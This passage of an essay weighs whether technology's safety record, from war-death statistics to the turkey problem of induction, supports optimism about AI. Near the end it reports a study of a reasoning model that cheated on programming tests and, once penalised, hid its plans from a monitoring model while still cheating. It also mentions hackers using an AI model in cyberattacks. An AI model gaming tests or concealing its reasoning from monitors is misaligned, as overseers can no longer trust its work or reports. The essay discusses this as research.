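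Clauset finds it mysterious that a model in which nothing changes fits two centuries of enormous political and technological change. One possible explanation is that Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so the world total hardly changed. Van Weezel (2020) similarly notes in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* that critics can call the idea of a long peace somewhat Eurocentric.

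### Studies that find a change

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) examined the same 95 wars and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the large ones, and looked for the date when the distribution of sizes changed most clearly. The best candidate was 1950, when the Korean War began. Nygård told Science Norway that the wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. But the date is uncertain, and Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

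In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, Hjort had looked only at the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The difference between earlier and later wars was clearest when he split them at 7 February 1965, during the Vietnam War. He calculated a p-value of 0.007 for this split, meaning that if nothing had changed, there would be a 0.7% chance of a difference this large. But choosing the date with the clearest difference makes a small p-value much easier to get. His general test for any change was not strong enough to reject a constant distribution, and a version designed to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06.

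In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*, Céline Cunen (2018) raised a related problem with the team's method. The method assumes exactly one abrupt change, so it gives a best date even when there was no change. Cunen answered that one should also estimate the size of the change, and some of her estimates clearly differed from zero. She also wrote that the team should perhaps have tested first for any change at all.

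*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) searches for any number of dates that divide the record into different periods, rather than assuming a single change. It penalizes each extra date, because adding dates always improves the fit. Fagan and colleagues used two kinds of penalty, were confident in a date only when both produced it, and first tested the procedure on artificial heavy-tailed data. They also included civil wars and other conflicts that Clauset had left out.

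They found changes in total battle deaths in 1913 and 1946. Across their datasets, they also found good evidence of a change in 1994, after the end of the Cold War, and weaker evidence of one in the 1830s. They found none in wars between non-state groups, which suggests that the method doesn't find changes everywhere.

The changes in 1913 and 1946 show that the world wars were unusually violent, but not that the years since have been unusually peaceful. By Clauset's count, nine large wars began between 1823 and 1913, or one every 10 years, compared with one every 13 years after 1939. Measured this way, the long peace is mostly a return to the nineteenth-century rate.

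*Pi-Change* (2026) reanalyses the same data with a method that uses prior information about where changes are likely, in this case the dates of major wars. It recovers two main breaks and removes several others. This is weak confirmation, because the method was given those dates in advance. In *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), Cunen and Hjort supplement the same data with evidence on how often certain words appear in books, an idea Pinker suggested to them. They acknowledge that this requires a strong assumption, that the wars and the words changed at the same time. The war records that Clauset, the Oslo team and Fagan and colleagues used end in 2007 at the latest, so they don't include the war in Ukraine.

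### Why the same wars give different answers

| | Wars studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts since AD 60 | No trend in the gaps between large conflicts |
| Clauset | 95 wars between states, counting the large ones | Consistent with no change |
| Hjort (University of Oslo) | The 51 deadliest of those 95 | Change most likely in 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | All 95 | Change most likely in 1950 |
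| Fagan and colleagues | Wars of all kinds | Changes near 1910, 1950 and 1994, and perhaps in the 1830s |

Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers study every war and others study only the largest. According to Hjort's post, the median war had about 11,800 battle deaths before 1945 and 5,300 afterwards. A study of all 95 wars can detect that fall, but the fall is mostly in the size of ordinary wars, so it is weak evidence of how bad the next great war might be. Studies of great wars address that question more directly, but they have far fewer cases.

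The choice between total deaths and deaths per head also matters. World population grew almost fivefold between 1850 and 2000, so the same number of war deaths was only about a fifth as large a share of the population in 2000 as in 1850. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel tested for a change in 1945 or 1950, and found a decline from 1950 only when they measured deaths per head. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes, in effect, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Deaths per head are still the better measure of one person's chance of dying in a war, but total deaths better show whether governments have improved at avoiding great wars.

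The starting date matters because a single war can be so large. If the long peace began in 1940 or 1945, it includes the Korean War, one of the deadliest since the Second World War. Starting it after Korea moves those deaths into the violent period and increases the contrast between the two periods.

The researchers also asked different questions, so both answers can be correct. Clauset asked whether a world without any change could have produced this record, and found that it could. The Oslo team assumed there was a change and asked when it most likely happened.

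### Causes as well as counts

Clauset's result doesn't show that the risk of large wars stayed the same. Of his 24 large wars, 19 came before 1940 and five after. That split is about 3.3 times as likely if the underlying rate halved in 1940 as if it never changed. Halving is close to the best fit, so no other simple change in the rate would fit much better. This is modest evidence for a decline, not enough to persuade a sceptic. But halving the number of large wars would be a great achievement, and Clauset's test would need another century to detect it, so the test can't establish whether it has already happened. Clauset himself says that his model can rule out only a dramatic change.

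Evidence about causes can be more informative than counts of wars. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. Today they share a currency, an open border and a military alliance, and neither is trying to recover territory from the other. Given these facts, we have good reason to think another war between them is very unlikely, and we don't need to wait a century for the counts to become statistically significant. This is mechanism-based induction, and it is why Pinker's list of changes is a better argument than the length of the peace.

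The proposed causes of a decline in war also need testing. Many scholars credit trade and alliances with reducing war, and an earlier study had linked trade and security ties to fewer military disputes. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated that analysis for full-scale wars and found no effect. Such wars are so rare that the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, a weakness it shares with Clauset's result. The same cause can also reduce the risk of war in one way and raise it in another. Clauset notes that closer economic ties may help to provoke nationalism, which can make war more likely.

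Nuclear deterrence, one of the most popular explanations of the long peace, could have made great wars rarer but much worse. Suppose that in the invented example at the start of this section, deterrence halves the number of wars, but the largest kind kills 100 million people instead of 10 million. Over the long run, war would kill more than four times as many people, even though most decades would be more peaceful and a historian would probably report a decline in war.

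## The turkey and the problem of induction

A historian who lived through only the peaceful decades in that example would be much like a turkey that takes a thousand days of free food as proof of human kindness. Critics of the track-record argument often tell the turkey's story. It is a separate objection from Hume's problem of induction, though they often treat the two as the same. Hume's problem gives us no reason to doubt optimists more than anyone else, but the turkey's story sometimes does, depending on what we know about the farmer.

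### Hume's problem

Hume published his argument in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748. One of his examples is that bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next piece to nourish us too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, this expectation assumes that cases we have not observed resemble the ones we have. Hume considered two ways to support the assumption and thought that both failed. Logic alone can't prove it, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change and the next piece will poison us. Experience can't support it either. The future has always resembled the past so far, but to conclude that it will keep doing so, we have to assume what we are trying to prove. Bertrand Russell made the same point in "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where he wrote that we have experience of "past futures, but not of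 future futures".

Hume's argument applies as much to predictions based on a known mechanism as to those based on counting past cases. Russell asks why we expect the sun to rise tomorrow. We might answer that it always has and, if challenged, cite the laws of motion, by which a spinning body keeps spinning unless something interferes. But our only reason to think those laws will hold tomorrow is that they have held until now.

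Pessimists' predictions also rely on induction. A biologist who warns about an engineered virus assumes that viruses will go on infecting cells as they always have. If Hume's argument refuted the optimist, it would refute the biologist as well, and nobody would have grounds to expect either safety or disaster. Russell adds that we would have no reason to expect to fall if we threw ourselves off a roof. A critic can't use the argument against optimists and then make predictions.

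Russell also thought that failed predictions do not discredit induction. Someone who has seen many white swans, and knows nothing else relevant, can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white. Black swans don't show that this reasoning was bad, because improbable things sometimes happen. But if the person also knows that colour varies a lot within many animal species, a conclusion about colour is especially likely to be wrong, however many white swans they have seen.

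This is a more useful criticism than Hume's, because it applies to some predictions and not to others. The heavy tail of war deaths is the same kind of extra knowledge. It gives us a reason to distrust a few quiet decades of war statistics, but not a few decades of data on human height.

Laplace's rule, which gave the estimate of 1.2% a year for nuclear use, doesn't escape Hume's problem, because it assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable. This means that their order makes no difference to what we should expect of them. Draws from an urn are exchangeable if we put each ball back, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a persistent worry that other subjects are less like urns. To judge whether next year's risk of nuclear use is like a draw from the same urn as the last 81 years, we have to study politics and weapons rather than the philosophy of induction.

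### Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

Russell introduces the chicken while describing how habit creates expectations in animals as well as people. A horse resists leaving a road it has often travelled, and domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them. But the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. Russell concludes that the chicken needed "more refined views" about how uniform nature is. In other words, it should have made better predictions, which suggests that Russell didn't think all predictions were equally bad.

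In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb credits Russell in a footnote and changes the chicken to a turkey. People feed the turkey every day, and each meal strengthens its belief that they look after its interests. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, they kill it. Taleb points out that the turkey felt safest when it was in the most danger.

Laplace's rule produces the same pattern. After one meal, it gives the turkey a 67% chance of a meal the next day. The chance rises to 99.0% after 100 meals and 99.9% after 1,000. The calculation is correct, but the days aren't exchangeable, because by day 1,001 the turkey is heavy enough to sell and the holiday is a day away.

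The farmer feeds the turkey in order to sell it, so every meal also brings its slaughter closer. Taleb therefore suggests that the turkey's experience may have been worse than useless. A turkey with no experience of farmers would at least have been unsure about them.

Taleb's other examples don't all have this feature. He quotes E. J. Smith, who reportedly said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about. Five years later, Smith was captain of the Titanic when it hit an iceberg. The iceberg's presence had nothing to do with his record, which was weak evidence about rare disasters for the same reasons that 81 years without nuclear war are. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Taleb estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data to learn the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days, and rarer events require more.

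The banks in *The Black Swan* are closer to the turkey. In the summer of 1982, according to Taleb, large American banks lost nearly all the money they had ever made when the Latin American countries they had lent to defaulted together. Lenders charge interest partly because a borrower may not repay, so the steady profits and the sudden loss came from the same loans. A longer run of profits would not have been reassuring if the banks had earned it by lending more to the same countries.

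In this chapter, Taleb treats the turkey's mistake and Hume's problem as the same thing, but in the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he separates his subject from the philosophers' logical problem. He writes that philosophers ask whether an exception is possible, whereas he is interested in how much a few extreme events matter. Taleb is right to separate them. As he himself remarks, the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The butcher also predicts the future from the past, in his case from the turkeys he has killed before. Hume's problem therefore applies to both of them and can't explain why only the turkey is surprised.

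### One record and several explanations

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argues that the chicken could predict future meals from past ones only if it already had some explanation of the farmer's behaviour, perhaps that he was fond of chickens. If it had guessed that he was fattening it for slaughter, it would have drawn a different conclusion from the same meals. Deutsch then imagines that the farmer starts bringing extra food. This would reassure a chicken that believes he is kind, but one that suspects he is fattening it should conclude that it is about to die.

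The likelihood ratio used earlier for nuclear war shows that the meals are little evidence of whether the farmer is kind. Suppose a kind farmer would certainly feed the turkey for 1,000 days, and so would a farmer who planned to kill it on day 1,001. The 1,000 meals are then equally likely under both explanations, so the ratio is 1. A turkey that began by thinking the two explanations equally probable should still think so after 1,000 meals.

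The turkey's meals are evidence against a constant, high risk of being killed. If the farmer killed at random with a 1% chance each day, the bird would have only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 days, so its survival all but rules that out. But the record can't rule out a danger that begins later, unless that danger would have shown some sign earlier.

Deutsch draws a much stronger conclusion, rejecting induction altogether. He jokes that the disappointment of trillions of chickens inductively justifies the conclusion that induction can't justify anything. Most philosophers disagree with him. Okasha writes that they think science obviously relies heavily on induction. But one can accept Deutsch's point about the farmer without giving up induction, since a bird that had seen older birds disappear every November would have excellent inductive evidence for the grimmer explanation.

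An explanation can also be wrong, and people can easily invent one for a trend they like. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb jokes that the turkey's economics department could always announce a new era of safety and support it with rigorous analysis. His target is the economist Ben Bernanke, who spoke in 2004 of a "great moderation", a lasting decline in economic instability, and had graphs and several explanations for it. The financial crisis came a few years later, when Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank.

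Deutsch would agree that many explanations are worthless, including some whose predictions come true. He recommends looking for a test for which rival explanations predict different results. The chicken learns nothing about the farmer's motives from another ordinary meal, but it could find out what happened to last year's chickens. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions*, which discusses Deutsch's later work, adds that a good explanation is hard to adjust. If the chicken can reconcile the theory that the farmer is kind with extra food, less food and an axe by the door, the theory does not explain very much.

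### Green, grue and the atomic bomb

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the difficulty exists even where nobody has hidden motives. Suppose we examine 1,000 emeralds, find that all are green, and conclude that all emeralds are green. Each stone seems to support the conclusion. Goodman invented the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All 1,000 emeralds are therefore grue as well as green.

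"All emeralds are green" implies that the next one we dig up will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue, without any emerald having to change colour. Both generalisations fit every emerald observed so far. Counting more green ones won't help us choose between them, because each also counts as grue once we have observed it, so we need some basis other than the count for deciding which prediction to make.

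The problem with "grue" can also arise with ordinary words. By July 1945, armies had used explosives for centuries, and no single bomb had ever destroyed a city. That record supported the generalisation "no bomb can destroy a city", but it also supported a narrower one, "no bomb powered by a chemical reaction can destroy a city". Only the broader generalisation implied that the atomic bomb the United States was about to drop on Hiroshima could not destroy a city.

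Physicists had good reason to prefer the narrower record, because splitting a uranium nucleus releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between a few atoms. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, trusted the broader record. According to Truman's memoirs, Leahy told him the bomb would never go off and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". This would not have helped Leahy, since "bomb" was as well established as any word in his profession. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the question of what separates good inductions from bad ones "seems to have no rewarding general answer", although it describes some partial ones. The philosopher John Norton thinks the answer comes from facts about each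 subject, as it did in 1945.

Goodman's puzzle is a problem for both sides of the debate about AI. Someone who says that powerful technologies make life safer has to explain why that generalisation is right, rather than a narrower one about technologies whose failures people could survive and correct. A critic who says only that the pattern might hold for every technology before AI but not for AI has done no more than Goodman did with emeralds. To show that AI is an exception, the critic has to identify a difference that would change the outcome, as fission did for bombs.

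### When the comparison with the turkey applies

Optimists have a strong reply, which is that the turkey story can be used to cast doubt on any safe record. Bridges that have stood for a century, vaccines that have protected millions of children and parents who feed their children every day all have long safe records, and nearly everyone who trusts them is right to. We also tell the turkey's story because of how it ends, and don't tell stories about pet hens that were fed until they died of old age. Even the turkey was right about its food 1,000 times and wrong only once, while predicting slaughter every morning would have made it wrong 1,000 times.

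This reply succeeds against anyone who offers the turkey story as evidence. The story shows that a safe record can mislead, which no serious optimist denies, but not that any particular record does.

The turkey comparison becomes a real argument when there is a specific reason to expect the pattern to break. A turkey that found a price list in the barn would have such a reason, as the physicists of 1945 did. The reason is especially strong if whatever produces the good results also increases the danger, as the banks' loans did. Such a reason can be wrong, and an optimist can dispute it on the facts.

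Many people have described the danger of AI, whereas nobody warned the turkey. Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, complains about banks that publish charts of possible "Black Swans", since an event can't be one if somebody has already acknowledged that it is possible. By that standard, an AI catastrophe would not be a black swan to anyone who has followed the debate. But a warning only gives people the chance to look for evidence, and a turkey that dismissed a warning about Thanksgiving would still be killed.

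Even without a specific reason to expect a pattern to break, a small chance of error can matter if the loss would be large and permanent. A turkey that is 99.9% sure of tomorrow's meal still has about a one in 1,000 chance of dying. If it could otherwise live for another 3,000 days, it should be willing to give up about three days of life to remove that risk. Permanence matters because people can learn from losses they survive, as when an engineer whose bridge collapses builds the next one differently. The turkey would have no chance to correct its mistake.

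Taleb expresses this as a rule about the burden of proof: "You need evidence of safety—not evidence of lack of safety". He says nobody needs proof that water is poisonous before declining to drink it, or that a gun is loaded before declining to play Russian roulette. These examples are persuasive partly because people lose nothing by declining. Someone dying of thirst might reasonably drink water that could be unsafe, and Bostrom assumes we are closer to that position when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery. Taleb's rule therefore doesn't settle whether to build a technology that could also save many lives, but it does mean that a good record is not enough by itself when the possible loss is large and waiting would do little harm.

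### Rules that are almost always right

The blogger Scott Alexander described a related mistake in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). In its opening story, a security guard at a pillow shop checks for robbers whenever he hears a noise, and it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking. His rule that it is just the wind is right 99.9% of the time, but it fails whenever there is a robber, which is the only time the shop needs him. Alexander says a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it could replace him.

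Because the rule is so accurate, it is easy to overlook how little effort it would take to do better. If one noise in 1,000 is a robber and each check takes a minute, a guard who always checks will spend about 17 hours investigating the wind for every robber he finds. That is probably worthwhile for the shop, even though his guesses are no more accurate than the rock's until the robber comes.

Another of Alexander's stories shows how an institution can come to rely on such a rule. A queen appoints experts to watch her island's volcano, which has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm, while others secretly consult a rock inscribed with the words "The volcano is not erupting." The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident experts, and her successors do the same. After 500 years every expert consults the rock, and then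 the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The queen's policy would look good for a very long time. If the chance of an eruption is one in 1,000 each year, an adviser with a 30-year career has a 97% chance of never seeing one, and the island has a 61% chance of having none in all 500 years. For most of that time, a ruler who judged advisers by their records could not discover that those with the best records were giving the worst advice.

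Alexander also warns that agreement among experts can create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were all using the same rule, such as Alexander's example "This potential threat won't destroy the world", their agreement added no evidence, and the person now thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller than the evidence supports. This criticism fits people who merely repeat that earlier fears came to nothing. It fits Deutsch, Ridley, and Narayanan and Kapoor less well, because they offer different explanations of why AI will not lead to disaster, and each can be examined separately.

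These rules are often good enough. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Alexander that people sometimes want only an answer that is almost always right. A columnist who wants to be right about most new gadgets can safely predict that each one will change very little. Pessimists can follow a fixed rule too. An adviser who announced every year that the volcano might erupt would always be correct, but just as useless to the queen.

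A useful expert would raise many false alarms. Suppose she warns of every eruption, but also raises the alarm in 1% of the quiet years. She will give about ten false alarms for each real one. Her warnings are still valuable, because the chance of an eruption in a year when she gives one is about 9%, rather than the usual 0.1%. The queen should evacuate the island whenever that costs less than about an eleventh of what an eruption would destroy. But an expert who raised the alarm at random in 1% of years would have almost the same record for centuries, so to tell them apart, the queen would have to ask both what they had seen in the lava.

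## What made past technologies safe, and whether it applies to AI

The queen's experts could settle their disagreement only with facts about the volcano. The philosopher John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that all induction likewise depends on facts about its subject matter, and that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two inferences of the same form. One is that because some samples of the metal bismuth melt at 271°C, all bismuth does. The other is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all wax does. Chemists trust inferences like the first enough that their textbooks report melting points measured on a few samples. The second is weak, and testing more samples from the same candle factory would not strengthen it.

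The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of one element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Bismuth could still be an exception, since some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. A chemist worried about this would learn more by finding out whether bismuth has more than one form than by melting another hundred samples.

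"Powerful technology" covers vaccines, tractors and hydrogen bombs, so it looks more like "wax", a name for many different substances, than "bismuth", the name of a single element. An optimist can look for a narrower group whose members are alike in the way that matters, such as products whose makers have to pay for accidents, much as a chemist can replace "wax" with the name of one pure hydrocarbon. The optimist then has to show that AI belongs to that group.

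Several philosophers, including Okasha and Thomas Kelly, have objected that Norton's theory leads to a regress. We know that elements are uniform only through other inductions, which need background facts of their own, and so on. Far enough back, somebody must have had only bare observations and, with no general facts to rely on, could never have made a first induction.

Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that the objection treats knowledge as a tower, in which each stone rests only on the stones below it. He thinks mature science is more like an arch, whose stones hold one another up. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses, and those ellipses are evidence for the law. This circle is not vicious, because the law and the ellipses each have other support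 as well.

The reply is convincing for bismuth because atomic physics independently explains why the samples agree. It helps less where the evidence is thin, since a few mistaken beliefs can also support one another. If the main evidence that societies tame their technologies is that past technologies turned out well, believing that societies do so can't add much support beyond the record itself.

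### Rival explanations of the record

In 1965, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman similarly argued that counting cases justifies a generalisation only when it is the best explanation of what we have counted. As *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* explains, he thought we must first be able to reject rival explanations by asking which is simpler, which is more plausible or which accounts for more of the facts.

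Most inventions, such as the bicycle, never had the power to cause a catastrophe, so we don't need safety inspectors or competitive markets to explain why they didn't. This explanation gives no reassurance about an invention that does have such power. An optimist can reject it only for the few technologies that could have killed a large share of humanity. The main example is nuclear weapons, and people still dispute whether safeguards or luck prevented a nuclear war.

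But the weakness of past technologies doesn't explain why road deaths per mile fell by 95%, since cars became more powerful over that period. The causes optimists cite may well explain the decline in ordinary harms, even if they had little to do with the absence of catastrophe.

We also can't rule out rival explanations that nobody has thought of. The chapter on Harman gives the example of a beachcomber who sees sandal prints and concludes that somebody walked there. If she has never heard of radioactive decay, she can't have ruled it out as the cause. Her conclusion is still sensible because she knows a lot about beaches, but people know much less about what keeps whole civilisations safe.

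### Rats, mice and people

Even a correct explanation of past cases may not apply to a new one. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops such as peanuts. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that they do so in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but this could have another cause, and it would be wrong to test the poisons on volunteers. So scientists had to decide whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

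One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding in one population holds in another unless we know of a relevant difference. Sean Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know, because we can name fewer differences. The track-record argument has the same weakness when its defenders demand proof that AI is different. But if we had to know exactly how aflatoxins affect people before using evidence from rats, we would no longer need that evidence, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

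His solution is to compare only the stages where a difference is likely to matter. Rats, mice and people all begin to break down aflatoxins in similar ways. In the next stage, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not. The poison also produced the same kind of mutation in rats as in human cells in a laboratory dish. Scientists concluded that rats were a better guide than mice, without tracing the whole process in people.

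Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, praises the method but notes that doctors extend the results of randomised drug trials to new patients without comparing mechanisms. This supports the optimist a little, since it shows that a count of past outcomes can sometimes be enough. But extending trial results works best when the people in the trial resemble those who will take the drug, and nobody can draw a representative sample of future technologies.

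Steel also warns that a change can destroy the arrangements that made earlier changes beneficial. He cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both rich and poor gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly before the next planting, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Wages fell, and landowners had less reason to provide the feasts and harvest bonuses that had secured them workers. AI could likewise weaken whatever made earlier technologies safe, for example by generating more complaints than courts and regulators can examine.

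People have proposed at least five causes of technology's safety record besides public alarm. Steel's method is to find the condition each cause depends on and check whether AI meets it.

### Correction after survivable accidents

People often make a technology safer by studying its failures. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 9% before it rebounded within minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too far too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the crash in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

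This kind of correction requires early failures that people can see and survive, and enough time to fix the fault before it causes something much worse. Suppose the worst accident a technology can cause doubles in size every year, and a repair takes three years. The next accident could then be eight times as bad as the first. If the size doubled every six months, the next accident could be 64 times as bad.

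Developers correct many of AI's ordinary faults, but a correction can hide a fault. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included its plan to cheat, so a second model could detect the cheating. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. The researchers learned this from a harmless failure, as the optimist would expect. But crash tests never made an air bag's defects harder to see, so a lack of visible faults is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for air bags.

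We don't know whether AI's first very serious failure will be survivable. Optimists expect weaker systems to fail in similar ways first, which would give people time to learn. Pessimists fear that a system could behave well until it has enough power for its faults to matter. A long list of small failures that engineers have fixed is consistent with both views. To choose between them, we need to know how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations.

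### The interest in safe products

Pinker used brakes and tyres to argue that a dangerous product is usually a bad one, so its makers want to improve it. Liability law and insurance strengthen that motive. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. In 1866 businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. The company lost money whenever one of these boilers exploded, and its inspectors saw far more boilers than any single owner did.

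Liability works only if victims can show which company harmed them and that company can pay. Insurers must also be able to estimate the risk. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and even a smaller disaster could cause more damage than a company could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. Its owners would have a financial reason to spend up to $5 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion in expected harm.

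Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that leading AI companies face heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to pay for the harm they cause. The law has since moved some way towards making them pay. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. A European Union directive extends no-fault liability to the makers of defective software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026.

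Insurers have been more cautious. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business cover. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk has no reason to send an inspector, though a few specialists do sell AI policies.

Self-driving cars show that the commercial motive for safety can work for AI. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business a little over a year later. In that case, it was clear what had happened and whose car had done it. Blame is much harder to assign when a criminal adapts one company's free model to attack another company's customers.

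AI developers would also die in a catastrophe, which gives them a motive for caution even without legal penalties. That motive is weaker in a race, because a developer who believes a rival will build the same system anyway may conclude that holding back would cost a fortune without making anyone, including the developer, much safer.

### Slow adoption

When a technology spreads slowly, later users can learn from what happened to earlier ones. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's work on electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Amar Bhidé makes a similar case in *The Boring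 Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), comparing AI to slowly evolving technologies such as telephones and vaccines.

The history of electricity shows that adoption was slow, but not that the delay protected anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of a game-playing program with self-driving cars is better evidence that slow adoption can protect people. AlphaZero could learn chess quickly because a lost game hurts nobody, and it became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved using data from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing.

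Slow adoption protects people only if it delays harmful uses at least as much as it delays defences. Generative AI has spread quickly by one measure, with about 40% of American adults adopting it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more and that many people may use AI only lightly. Their reply is a good argument against expecting the economy to change overnight, but it is less reassuring about misuse, which requires only one skilled criminal.

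Slow change may also go unnoticed. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objects more generally that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Recent cyberattacks give some support to both sides. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers could do this without slow physical changes such as redesigning a factory. But only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and the hackers relied mostly on ordinary, widely available tools.

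Organisations can often stop familiar methods of attack with defences that already exist, but they can be slow to adopt them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in such defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they answer a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far but thinks its risks are not normal. He points to cyberattacks and biological threats, and argues that AI's emergent capabilities, abilities that nobody planned, justify restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, so their case for adaptation depends partly on governments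 becoming more willing to do so.

### Competition among many actors

Competitors have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. On 1 February 2019, security researchers at Google told Apple, its main rival in phone software, that hacked websites were exploiting flaws in iPhones, and gave it seven days to respond. Apple released a fix six days later. Competition can also stop any one company or system from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

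Ridley relies on this second effect when he compares AIs to sharks and viruses, which kill people but never take over because rivals keep them in check. Some predators have also destroyed other species without taking over. Brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about 40 years they had wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. The snakes survived the loss of the birds because they could eat lizards.

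The snakes did not take over the world, so Ridley's generalisation still holds, but that did not protect the birds. A species is safest when it has lived with its predators long enough to evolve defences, or when the predators would starve before eating all of its members. People have no such history with advanced AI, and an AI would not need people as a predator needs its prey.

Many companies already compete to build AI, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That makes control by a single system less likely. Whether the strongest systems will protect people depends on how developers train them and what their owners want, and we can't infer either from the number of companies.

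Competition may also weaken the other causes of safety. The Rational Optimist Society's article on Ridley's speech links competition to his 1993 book *The Red Queen*, about species that must keep evolving just to hold their place, and presents it as good news because rivalry would keep every AI improving. But faster improvement leaves less time to study each accident and adds to the pressure to cut corners that Kolt describes.

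### Tools that act only when people use them

Most dangerous objects do nothing until somebody decides to use them. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun during the Second World War but never used it in battle, at least partly because its leaders feared retaliation. To prevent a tabun attack, the Allies only had to influence a few people who wanted to survive.

This protection works only when the technology can't do harm unless a person decides to use it. Some older technologies could already do harm without such a decision. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and disabled thousands of machines, apparently far more than he intended. People have therefore coped with technologies that act without further instructions, although Morris's program could not change its methods when administrators began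 to remove it.

People now give AI agents a goal and let them choose the steps. The OpenAI model that cheated on its programming tasks worked out how to do so on its own. The researchers caught it, so the case is only slight evidence of danger. It is better evidence that a model can do things nobody decided it should do, since the tests were meant to reward working programs.

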